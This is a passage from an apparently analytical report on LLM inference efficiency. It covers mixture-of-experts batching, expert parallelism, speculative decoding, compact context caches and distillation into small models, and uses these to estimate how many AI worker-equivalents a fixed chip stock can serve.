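The table compares the results of this calculation for Kimi K3's routed experts and for a dense model, which uses every weight for every token. Both have 2.72 trillion weights.

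| Tokens in the batch | Share of experts read | Weights read per token | Saving in reading over dense | Saving in arithmetic over dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 49 billion | 56× | 56× |
| 10 | 16.5% | 45 billion | 6.1× | 56× |
| 100 | 83.5% | 23 billion | 1.2× | 56× |
| 1,000 | 100% | 2.7 billion | none | 56× |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.27 billion | none | 56× |

The formula assumes that tokens choose experts independently and evenly. Real routing is uneven, so a batch reads somewhat fewer experts than the table shows.

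The model saves the same proportion of arithmetic at every batch size because each token is processed only by the experts it uses. But the chips must read the weights of every expert used by any token in the batch. By 100 tokens, they read almost as much as they would for the dense model. The 56-fold saving in arithmetic translates fully into more output only once the work is compute-bound.

That takes a very large batch. Kimi K3 multiplies 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations. Current chips do this no faster than ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, according to DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At that speed, a GB200 rack can do 625 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. To keep the arithmetic units busy, each expert must process about 166 tokens every time the rack reads its weights. Only one token in 56 goes to each expert, so the batch needs about 9,300 tokens. A dense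 model in the same format would need about 166. An operator can reach 9,300 with far fewer users by mixing in prefill work, which contributes thousands of tokens per request.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, produces far more tokens per server when requests are batched. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens a second for a single user on a server of H20s, which are slower Nvidia chips for the Chinese market. With requests batched over 16 chips, each server produced 4,670 tokens a second, 17 times as many.

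### Spreading the experts over many chips

Operators collect such large batches by giving each chip a different set of experts, a method called expert parallelism. When Kimi K3 runs on 32 chips, each chip holds 28 of the 896 experts in every layer. After the router chooses experts for each token, the chips send the token's numbers to the chips that hold those experts, which send back the results.

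Suppose the 32 chips serve 100 users each. If every chip held a full copy of the model, each expert would receive about two tokens per step, and every chip would read most of the 1.5 terabytes. If the experts are instead divided among the chips, each expert receives about 57 tokens per step, drawn from all 3,200 users, and each chip reads only its own experts. DeepSeek gives the same two reasons for this method in its *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025): larger batches make the arithmetic more efficient, and each chip reads less memory, so users wait less.

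DeepSeek also published a day's statistics from this system, which ran on H800s, the Chinese-market version of the H100. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reports that the system produced 168 billion output tokens that day, at an average of 20–22 tokens a second per user. At that speed, it was generating about 90,000 responses at once on average. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that each eight-chip server produced 14,800 tokens a second during decode. Each server therefore served about 700 users at once.

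Others have since reproduced the approach. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second per server on 96 H100s, in a benchmark with 2,000-token inputs. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 tokens a second per server with 4,096-token inputs on H20s, which have about 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed. That is about a quarter of the H100 result despite the longer inputs, so chips with slow arithmetic can still be useful for decode if fast links connect them.

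### Slow links and busy experts

The links between chips must carry a lot of data. For each expert a token uses, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sends 7,168 one-byte numbers and returns 7,168 two-byte numbers, or 21.5 kilobytes in total. With six experts in each of 61 layers, one token generates about 7.9 megabytes of traffic if all its experts are on other chips. A home internet connection of one gigabit a second could carry 16 tokens a second for all users combined. The transfers must also happen in sequence, two per layer. If each took 10 milliseconds, which is plausible between distant cities, a single token would take more than a second.

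Inside a data centre, good engineering can hide most of this communication time. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates that one byte of traffic accompanies 6,144 operations, so a chip that does 1,979 trillion operations a second, such as the H800, needs links of about 320 gigabytes a second for communication to keep up with computation. DeepSeek found that communication took less time than computation in each expert layer. Running the two at the same time made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as in strong systems that overlapped them less closely.

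*Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) reports much less favourable results from a simulation of 192 ways of serving Kimi K3, in which communication took 89% of the time on average. The averages add computation time to communication time as if the two never overlapped, but perfect overlap would cut the mean only from 1.29 seconds to 1.16. The choice of network and how the model was divided mattered far more, since the fastest arrangement took 0.23 seconds and the slowest 3.55. The simulation's average includes arrangements that a competent operator would avoid, whereas DeepSeek's result comes from one carefully tuned system.

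Uneven routing wastes capacity even on fast links. If the chips in a group receive 1,000 tokens each on average and the busiest receives 1,500, the others must wait for it, and the group works at two thirds of its capacity. Developers train routers to spread tokens evenly, but repetitive text, a change of subject or a foreign language can still overload particular experts, according to *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* by St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026). Operators can copy busy experts onto several chips or move them. Moonshot's software library MoonEP gives every chip the same load however uneven the routing is, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI Open Sources MoonEP Parallelism Library*.

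A fixed chip stock could therefore run more AI workers in a few well-connected data centres than scattered across many small sites. If one group of chips serves 10,000 Kimi K3 users, it reads 0.27 billion expert weights per token. If 100 separate sites serve 100 users each, each site reads 23 billion per token, 84 times as many, and needs its own 1.5-terabyte copy of the model.

Smaller sparse models need less hardware. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, fits easily on one server. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes how engineers ran it on an older AMD chip, in a server without the network hardware that usually connects such machines. They had to repair software libraries and enable 4-bit expert calculations on a chip that the original software didn't support. Old chips can still run models like this, but each type may need similar work.

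### How small the active share can get

If training compute is the only constraint, experiments have not yet found a point at which activating a smaller share of the experts stops improving the model. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) kept the number of active experts fixed and varied the total from 2 to 256. At every compute budget, the best model was the sparsest, with 0.8% of its experts active, and the advantage grew with the budget. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also found that greater sparsity lowered the achievable loss at all five of its budgets. But the largest budget in *Towards Greater Leverage* was 3 × 10²⁰ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the training compute Davidson assumed for GPT-4.

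If stored size is the constraint, the answer is very different. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) estimates that the best active share is 40% for a 30-billion-parameter model and 22% for a 671-billion-parameter one. In practice it favors a lower share, because the last increases towards the optimum bring small gains for a lot of extra compute. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) also finds an optimum, but it doesn't change with model size. The paper suggests that studies with broad sweeps, such as one by Abnar and colleagues that found otherwise, may not have trained their large models long enough.

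The two groups of results are compatible. Giving a model more idle experts adds almost no arithmetic, so it helps when only computation is scarce. When memory is scarce, a lower active share means doing less computation with the same weights, which eventually reduces quality. Actual models fit this explanation. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists 94 open models. Those with at least a trillion parameters activate 3.0% to 6.3% of their parameters for each token, while those with 35 billion or fewer, which people can run on much less hardware, activate 8% to 21%.

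Mixture-of-experts can also make training harder. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in V4's training loss to extreme values in the expert layers, and routing appeared to make these values worse. It found two techniques that kept training stable but couldn't fully explain why they worked.

### Sparser models, but not always cheaper tokens

Mixtral 8x7B, which popularised the design in December 2023, activated 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters, or 28%, by DigitalOcean's figures. The lowest share among leading open models fell to 5.5% with DeepSeek-V3 a year later and to 3.2% with Kimi K2 in July 2025. It has changed little since then, and the sparsest models on Raschka's list, from September and November 2026, activate 2.9%.

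Raschka's figures also allow a comparison of successive models from the same developer.

| Earlier model | Active share | Later model | Active share | Change in active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 9.4% | Qwen3.5 397B | 4.3% | 22 to 17 billion |
| GLM-4.5 | 9% | GLM-5 | 5.4% | 32 to 40 billion |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 3.1% | 37 to 49 billion |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.1% | Mistral Large 4 | 5.2% | 41 to 52 billion |
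| MiniMax M2 | 4.3% | MiniMax M3 | 5.4% | 10 to 23 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 3.2% | Kimi K3 | 3.7% | 32 to 104 billion |

Four of the six became sparser, but only one needs less arithmetic per token for its weights. The other developers made their models larger overall, presumably to improve quality. Kimi K3 uses a larger share of its parameters for each token than its predecessor did, although Moonshot describes it as sparser. The share of experts that are active fell from 2.1% to 1.8%, but the parameters that every token uses grew from about 1% of the model to 2%.

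DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows that active parameters can also fall without a loss of quality. It activates 13 billion parameters, about a third as many as V3.2, yet scored higher on most benchmarks when DeepSeek compared the two before their final stages of training. It activates 4.6% of its parameters, only a slightly smaller share than V3.2, so better data and training methods probably explain more of the gain than sparsity does. It also needs longer reasoning to match V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, which offsets some of the saving. Its successor, V4.1-Flash, activates 8 billion parameters in prefill and 16 billion in decode, which should suit agents that read far more than they write.

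For GB200 and GB300 racks, the baseline of 65 million to 650 million worker-equivalents already includes most of the benefit of sparsity, because it assumes Kimi K2.6, which uses 3.2% of its parameters for each token. In Epoch AI's model of a GB200 rack, a short request takes 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, about 0.8 of it for the weights. If a new model halved the active parameters at the same quality, the total would fall to 1.1 milliseconds and the rack's maximum output would rise by 36%. The gain would be smaller for long inputs, where attention takes up more of the time. If keeping the same quality required twice as many stored weights, the rack would need about 2,900 simultaneous users to reach its new maximum, compared with 870 now.

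## Speculative decoding and smaller context caches

When a chip spends most of its time fetching data from memory, an operator can get more tokens from each pass in two ways. Speculative decoding produces several tokens per user in each pass, and a smaller context cache lets each pass serve more users. Both draw on the same idle arithmetic capacity, so using one leaves less for the other.

### Drafting and checking

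A language model writes only one token per pass, but it can check several at once, as it does in prefill. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) uses this to speed up decode. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. The main model then calculates its own probabilities at each position in one pass and keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects. It also adds one token of its own, either to replace the rejected token or to follow the draft if it accepts every token. In one example, a 38-token sentence about the Nikkei share index took nine passes of the main model.

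Suppose the drafter picks token x, to which it gave probability q(x) and the main model gives probability p(x). The main model accepts x with probability:

**min(1, p(x) ÷ q(x))**

After a rejection, the system draws a replacement from the remainder, which is the amounts by which p exceeds q, scaled up to add to 1. In the table, the drafter proposes "dog" too often and "cat" too rarely.

| Next token | Main model (p) | Drafter (q) | Chance of acceptance | Drafted and accepted | Added after rejection | Total |
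|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| dog | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| fox | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The totals match the main model's probabilities whichever drafter is used. Token x appears as an accepted draft with probability q × min(1, p/q), which is the smaller of p and q. Because p and q each add up to 1 over all tokens, the total chance of rejection equals the sum of the amounts by which p exceeds q. Replacements therefore add exactly what each token lacks, bringing its probability up to p.

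In theory, then, speculative decoding doesn't reduce output quality. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that outputs with and without drafting weren't always identical, because chips round numbers slightly differently when they group calculations differently. Average answer length varied by up to about a tenth, but in no consistent direction, and it also varied when the researchers changed the batch size without drafting. In the formula for the worker multiplier, relative success is therefore about 1 and token inflation about zero, so only the speed-up matters.

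### Tokens per pass

If the main model accepts each drafted token with the same probability a, a pass yields one token for certain, a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on. With g drafted tokens, these add up to:

**expected tokens per pass = (1 − a^(g+1)) ÷ (1 − a)**

In the cat and dog example, a is 0.8. The table gives the results for that rate.

| Drafted tokens | Tokens per pass | Main model's arithmetic per token |
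|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00× |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.11× |
| 2 | 2.44 | 1.23× |
| 4 | 3.36 | 1.49× |
| 10 | 4.57 | 2.41× |

Longer drafts bring diminishing gains, and at this acceptance rate they cannot average more than five tokens per pass. The computation per pass keeps growing with draft length because the main model processes every drafted token, including those it rejects.

Drafting also takes time. If the drafter proposes g tokens per pass and needs a fraction c of the main model's time for each, the speed-up is the number of tokens produced per pass divided by 1 + gc. With g = 4 and c = 0.05, it is 3.36 ÷ 1.2, or 2.8. Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of two to three times on T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) applied the method to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, without changing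 the model.

A drafter that is too large for its main model removes much of the gain from speculative decoding. Liu and colleagues paired Llama-3-70B with a 1-billion-parameter drafter that took 12.5% of the main model's time per token, and Qwen3-8B with a 0.6-billion-parameter drafter that took about 37.5%. Drafting three tokens for Qwen3-8B therefore took longer than a full pass of the main model. The Qwen pair gained much less on school mathematics, even though its acceptance rate was higher (81% against 75%). Its drafter also needed its own context cache, which increased the memory per token of context by 77%.

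### Better drafters

Later methods build the drafter into the main model. EAGLE adds a single layer that predicts further tokens from the main model's intermediate results. Multi-token prediction, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, trains extra prediction layers together with the main model. Liu and colleagues tested multi-token prediction on GLM-4.5-Air, whose published weights include only the first of these layers, so the software had to reuse that layer for later positions. On difficult science questions, acceptance fell from 92% for the first drafted token to 68% for the second and 38% for the third.

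The simplest drafter uses no model and copies phrases that have already appeared in the text. It usually works less well than EAGLE but can outperform it on code editing, where much of the output repeats the input.

These built-in drafters still write one token after another, so they must be shallow to be fast. DFlash, a drafter from 2026, predicts all positions at once, so it can use more layers. But it chooses each token without knowing the others, so where both "of course" and "no problem" would fit, it may write "of problem". *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a small component that adjusts each choice to fit the token before it. The table shows the average number of tokens per pass with Qwen3-4B as the main model and seven drafted tokens.

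| Drafter | Mathematics | Programming | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE-3 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| DFlash | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| DSpark | 5.6 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

Cheng and colleagues trained all three drafters on the same data. They tested the models only without extended reasoning.

### Why busy chips gain less

Epoch AI estimates that the best current speculative decoding methods triple decode output at a fixed batch size. They don't speed up prefill, so the overall gain is 1.6 to 2 times, and only when decode is memory-bound. In Epoch AI's model of a GB200 rack serving short requests, tripling decode speed cuts memory time for B users from 869 + 0.5B milliseconds to about a third of that, but the arithmetic still takes at least 1.5B milliseconds.

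| Users in the batch | Tokens per second without drafting | Tokens per second with drafting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 326,000 | 3.0× |
| 400 | 374,000 | 667,000 | 1.8× |
| 869 | 667,000 | 667,000 | none |

Drafting lets the rack reach its maximum with about 220 users instead of 870, and each user receives text about four times as fast. It doesn't raise the maximum, and rejected tokens would lower it. If they increased decode arithmetic by 49%, as in the example with four drafted tokens, the maximum would fall to about 570,000. On a fixed stock of chips with full batches, speculative decoding therefore makes AI workers faster but doesn't increase their number.

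The measured benefit shrinks as batch size grows. On an H100 running Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues found that EAGLE made school mathematics 1.73 times as fast for one user but only 1.21 times as fast in a batch of 128. They also found that drafting several alternative continuations and checking up to 21 tokens together was slower than no drafting in a batch of 64. *AgentSpec* (2026) found that EAGLE-3 and phrase copying were also slower than no drafting in agent workloads when the maximum batch size exceeded 32. Benchmarks can hide part of the problem, since *SPEED-Bench* (2026) found that tests with random input tokens overestimated output with drafting by 23% on average.

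One remedy is to check fewer drafted tokens when chips are busy. DSpark estimates how likely each drafted token is to be accepted and drops those that aren't worth checking at the current load. DeepSeek had previously drafted only one token at a time, because longer drafts of fixed length reduced total output under heavy load. On live traffic, DSpark raised total output by 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 80 tokens a second per user, and by 52% for V4-Pro at 35. Cheng and colleagues also report a 661% gain for V4-Flash at 120 tokens a second, but caution that the old system could barely run at that speed. They explain that cache memory and the number of waiting users usually keep DeepSeek's batches well below the size at which arithmetic becomes the limit.

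Mixture-of-experts models can gain more from speculative decoding in large batches than dense models can, because they stay memory-bound up to larger batch sizes. They gain little with a single user. If tokens choose experts independently, checking five positions at once with Kimi K3 would raise the number of weights read from 104 billion to about 289 billion, because different positions use different experts. At 3.36 tokens per pass, that is 86 billion per token, a saving of only 17%. Neighbouring tokens probably share some experts, which would increase the saving.

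### How the cache comes to dominate

Epoch AI notes that coding sessions can easily reach several hundred thousand tokens. At 256,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6 needs about 9 gigabytes of cache per session, compared with 500 gigabytes for its weights. Each session adds another cache to read, so the caches for 56 such sessions are about as large as the weights. With 500 sessions, the caches make up 4,480 of the 4,980 gigabytes that the rack reads at each step, or 90%. If each session had only 8,000 tokens of context, the share would be 22%.

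Larger batches can't solve this problem. If the model reads the whole cache for every token, output can never exceed the following limit:

**maximum tokens per second = memory speed ÷ cache per user**

At its full rated speed, a GB200 rack reads 576 terabytes a second from memory. If each token requires reading a 9-gigabyte cache, the rack can generate at most 64,000 tokens a second, about a tenth of the maximum for short requests. Halving the cache would double this limit and let twice as many sessions fit in memory.

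Model designers have cut the cache far more than that. The table compares the memory that five designs would need for the same session, excluding small fixed-size stores.

| Model | Cache per token | 256,000-token session |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V1 | 389,000 bytes | 100 GB |
| Llama-3-70B | 328,000 bytes | 84 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35,000 bytes | 9.0 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3,600 bytes | 0.9 GB |
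| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.23 GB |

### Shared heads, latents and sparse attention

Attention uses many parallel units, called heads, to capture different relationships in the text. In the original design, each head stores its own keys and values. Llama-3-70B has 64 heads, but each group of eight shares one set of keys and values, which makes the cache an eighth of the size.

Kimi K2.6 uses latent compression, in which each layer stores one short list of numbers per token, the latent, with the information all its heads need. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly triples or quadruples the arithmetic of attention during decode compared with ordinary heads, which leaves less idle capacity for speculative decoding. By the lower of Epoch AI's two estimates, attention for a short request takes about 0.2 milliseconds of arithmetic and 0.5 milliseconds of cache reading. Drafting four tokens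 with an 80% acceptance rate would cut the reading to 0.15 milliseconds but raise the arithmetic to 0.3. Because the arithmetic would then take longer than the reading, drafting would give a gain of about 1.6 times instead of 3.4 where cache reading takes most of the time.

Sparse attention reads only the parts of the cache that seem relevant to the next token. A small component called the indexer scores the earlier entries, and the layer reads those with the highest scores. *DeepSeek-V4* also merges cache entries. Some layers merge the entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, then read only the most relevant merged entries. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and read all the merged entries. Every layer also keeps the most recent tokens unmerged, because they usually matter most. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro's cache is 10% of the size of V3.2's, and each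 new token takes 27% as much arithmetic.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose layers also share caches with each other. Its 890 bytes per token come from three savings:

1. Each entry has a latent of 512 numbers and a search key of 128, all in 4 bits. With their scales, they take up 356 bytes.
2. In the first half of the model, 18 layers share three caches. Each of these caches merges two tokens into one entry, so together they add 1.5 entries per token.
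3. The 20 layers of the second half share one unmerged cache, which adds one more entry. The total is 2.5 entries of 356 bytes.

If each of these 38 layers stored an entry for every token, the cache would be 15 times larger. Each layer also reads only part of the cache, at most 512 selected entries and the last 128 tokens. The indexer still searches the full context in a few layers, but in later layers in the second half it searches only 16,384 candidates. As a result, extending the context from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the arithmetic per output token by only a quarter.

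The second half's shared cache comes from the first half's output, so during prefill nearly all input tokens can skip the second half, which almost halves the computation.

DeepSeek reports little loss of quality from these changes. It describes the loss from 4-bit caching as marginal, though it kept the recent-token cache at 8 bits because it was sensitive to rounding. V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash, but it has almost twice as many parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. Those advantages could hide a loss from the smaller cache.

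A linear attention layer needs no growing cache because it condenses all earlier text into a store of fixed size, which it updates with each token. A fixed store can't preserve every detail of a long text, so designers usually combine linear layers with some that keep a full cache. If one layer in four keeps a full cache, the growing cache is a quarter of the size it would be if every layer kept one.

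### Paging and reuse

Operators can also waste less cache memory. A simple serving system reserves enough space for each user to have the longest conversation it allows. If that limit is 128,000 tokens and the average conversation reaches 32,000, three quarters of the space stays empty. Paging divides the memory into small blocks and assigns them as a conversation grows, so about four times as many users fit in this example. vLLM, the serving software in Liu and colleagues' experiments, works this way. Paging doesn't reduce how much data the chips must read for each user.

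Prefix reuse saves computation by keeping the cache between requests that start with the same text. Suppose an agent takes 100 turns, each adding 2,000 tokens. If the chips reprocess the whole context each turn, they process 2,000 tokens in the first turn, 4,000 in the second, and so on up to 200,000 in the last, for a total of 10.1 million. With reuse, they process only the 200,000 new tokens, about 50 times fewer.

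The operator must store the cache while the agent runs a program or waits for a person. For this 200,000-token session, Kimi K2.6's cache takes up 7 gigabytes and V4.1-Flash's 0.18. DeepSeek keeps the main cache on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours. It keeps the cache of recent tokens in ordinary server memory for only a few minutes, because users rarely need it later. If the recent-token cache is missing, the system reconstructs it approximately by processing the last 128 tokens again. An exact reconstruction would need 128 tokens for every layer, or thousands in total. DeepSeek found that the approximation barely affected the quality of answers. Discarding the recent-token cache and using a smaller main cache together reduce long-term storage per session to about an eighth of what V4-Flash needs.

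### What works on existing models

Some of these methods work on any finished model, while others require a new one.

| Method | Training needed |
|---|---|
| Separate drafter, phrase copying, paging, prefix reuse | None for the main model |
| EAGLE, DSpark | Only the drafter, with the main model unchanged |
| 4-bit cache and narrower search in V4.1-Flash | Added during post-training |
| Shared heads, latents, shared layer caches, linear attention | Usually built in from the start |

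DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the beginning. Engineers can also convert some finished models to sparse attention or shared heads by training them further, which takes much less computing power than training a new model from scratch.

The baseline for GB200 and GB300 racks already includes speculative decoding and latent compression, so most of the remaining gain on those chips would come from newer cache designs. For a request with 128,000 tokens already cached and 1,000 to write, a rack running Kimi K2.6 spends about 26 milliseconds reading the user's cache at the corrected memory speed. With 1,000 users, each request's share of weight reading and fixed delays adds another 8 milliseconds. A cache as small as V4.1-Flash's would cut the 26 milliseconds to less than one, reducing the total from 34 to about 9 and raising output almost fourfold. The estimate for long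 agent tasks would rise from 16 million to 160 million worker-equivalents to roughly 60 million to 600 million. This calculation ignores the time needed to process new input and assumes that the rest of the model runs at the same speed.

Operators could get much of this gain without training a new model, because DeepSeek has published V4.1-Flash's weights. DeepSeek claims the model's reasoning is comparable to Kimi K3's, but acknowledges that it trails much larger models on scientific agent tasks that need expert knowledge.

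## Distillation and small models as the main supply of AI labour

If a small model can do most of the tasks a much larger one can, operators can run more AI workers on the same chips by giving those tasks to the small model. Distillation is one way to make such a model (the student) from a larger one (the teacher).

### Learning from a larger model

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) credits distillation to a 2015 paper by Hinton and colleagues. In ordinary training, a model reads a text and learns to give a higher probability to the token that came next. In distillation, it learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. Hinton and colleagues argued that the probabilities of the wrong tokens also carry information, because they show which mistakes are nearly right.

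Suppose a training text reads "She poured milk into her tea", and the models must predict the last word.

| Next token | Ordinary target | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| tea | 1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| bowl | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training tells the student only that "tea" was correct. The teacher's column also shows that "coffee" was more likely and "bowl" was possible. The student learns by reducing this loss:

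**distillation loss = −τ² × Σ p(a) × ln q(a)**

Here p(a) and q(a) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token a, and the sum covers all tokens. In the example, with τ = 1, the loss is 0.97. It would fall to its minimum of 0.90 if the student matched the teacher. Raising the temperature τ flattens both sets of probabilities, so unlikely tokens count for more. At τ = 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Developers can mix this loss with the ordinary one, but Busbridge and colleagues found that pure distillation at τ = 1 worked about as well as any other setting.

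A developer can instead train the student on text the teacher has written, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. This requires only the teacher's text, not its probabilities. DeepSeek used this method to make small versions of its reasoning model R1. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) reports that a version with 7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither of those models reasons at length before answering, so part of the small model's advantage probably came from using more tokens.

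A student model trained only on the teacher's solutions gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. The developer can provide that practice by having the student attempt problems and the teacher correct the attempts, for example by supplying the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position. This takes more computation because the student has to generate new attempts throughout training.

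### When a teacher helps

Busbridge and colleagues trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data or computing power, ordinary training always matched distillation.

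Running the teacher can take more computation than training the student. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about 6. A student with 1 billion parameters needs about 6 billion operations per training token, while a teacher with 10 billion parameters needs another 20 billion to supply its probabilities. Distillation then takes more than four times as much computation as ordinary training on the same text, unless the developer stores the probabilities and reuses them for other students.

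A better teacher can produce a worse student because its predictions are harder for the student to reproduce. This effect is called the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the best teacher is about 2.5 times as large as the student. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size matters only through how well the teacher predicts text, and that a fixed size ratio is a special case.

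On a fixed chip stock, these conditions mostly favour distillation. Good teachers already exist, though students would eventually need better ones. Moving chips from training to inference would also leave smaller training budgets, and distillation has its advantage at smaller budgets. But these experiments measured only how well students predict English web text, and the largest student was far smaller than today's leading models.

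### The case for small models

Belcak and colleagues argue that small models should do most of the work in software agents. They define a small model as one that runs fast enough for one user on a common consumer device, which in 2025 meant roughly fewer than 10 billion parameters. An agent often repeats a few narrow operations, such as extracting a date from an email or calling a tool in a fixed format, and uses few of a large model's abilities. Belcak and colleagues cite an 8-billion-parameter model from Salesforce that outperformed GPT-4o at calling tools. They estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters.

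That comparison overstates how much arithmetic a small model saves over current mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters per token, so a 7-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights needs between a fifth and a quarter as much arithmetic. The small model also needs far less memory, which matters most to operators with few chips or few users.

Small models have been improving quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure this by comparing each model with a family of reference models:

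**capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters**

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores, and its density is that count divided by its actual parameter count. MiniCPM-3-4B has a density of about 3, so with 4 billion parameters it scores about as well as a reference model with 12 billion. Among 29 open models released since early 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that pace, a model with under 6 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter model from a year earlier.

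Xiao and colleagues attribute the growth largely to more and better training data. Distillation seems to have contributed little. They examined several models distilled from larger ones, in some cases after pruning (removing the less important weights). All but one had a lower density than the original model, possibly because the developers hadn't trained them for long enough.

The density figures come from five benchmarks, and some developers may have trained their models on similar questions, which would inflate the scores. Density also doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that future measurements should include the computation used per answer.

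### What small models lack

Knowledge of rare facts seems hard to compress into smaller models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on about 1,300 questions of increasing obscurity, such as the year in which a little-known institution was founded. Models have to store such facts because they can't work them out by reasoning, and earlier research suggests that they store only 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A comparison of 100 open models found no statistically significant improvement in newer models over older ones of the same size. Scores at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, whereas they would have risen by about 1.3 points a month if factual knowledge had followed the densing law.

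An agent can look facts up instead of remembering them. Belcak and colleagues cite a 7.5-billion-parameter model that, with access to a large text database, predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. But searching uses extra input tokens, and the agent has to recognise when it needs to search. Another option is a mixture-of-experts model, which can store many facts while using little arithmetic per token. Li found that these models' factual knowledge depends more on their total parameters than on their active ones.

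Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If an agent must complete 150 steps without an error, a success rate of 99.5% per step gives it a 47% chance of finishing, while 99% gives it a 22% chance. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, and Belcak and colleagues expect operators to divide complex jobs into simple parts, though a person or a larger model still has to divide them correctly. Smaller models can do some long tasks, as Qwen3.8-27B did on the software problems in DeepSWE.

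Small models are harder to train for unfamiliar problems. Belcak and colleagues accept that large models usually have a better general understanding of language than small ones of the same generation, but argue that a developer can close the gap by training a small model for a particular task. They suggest collecting 10,000 to 100,000 examples from an agent's past work, but nobody has such examples for a new kind of problem. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) estimates that models people can run on their own hardware could handle chat tasks relevant to 69.6% of US GDP, but reasoning tasks relevant to only 23.3%. It treats both figures as upper bounds, and it tested single questions rather than long jobs.

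A student model may also learn to imitate its teacher's answers without learning what makes them correct. Training it on confident answers about facts it is too small to store may teach it to sound confident when it is wrong. Training it on its own corrected attempts should help. The problem is easier to detect in programming or mathematics, where answers can be tested, than in a business report, where a polished style can hide it.

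### Measuring the value of professional work

In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) compared five open models on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing accounts or planning factory schedules. The tasks come from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark with a human expert's work for each task. A machine judge compared the AI output with the expert's without knowing which was which. If the AI output won or tied, Zeinali and colleagues valued it at the expert's working time multiplied by the occupation's median wage, and if it lost, they valued it at zero. They subtracted chip rental costs, measured the energy used by the processors and memory, and weighted the results by each occupation's share of the economy.

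The table gives averages per task. The last column estimates chip time by dividing the rental cost by the hourly price of a chip.

| Model | Net value | Rental cost | Time | Energy (MJ) | Net value per MJ | Net value per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | $72.27 | $1.92 | 22.7 min | 0.430 | $168 | about $300 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $63.69 | $4.12 | 51.0 min | 0.516 | $123 | about $105 |
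| Gemma 4 31B | $40.52 | $0.86 | 7.7 min | 0.097 | $418 | about $325 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $37.75 | $1.98 | 22.2 min | 0.137 | $276 | about $130 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | $34.76 | $1.12 | 15.3 min | 0.103 | $336 | about $215 |

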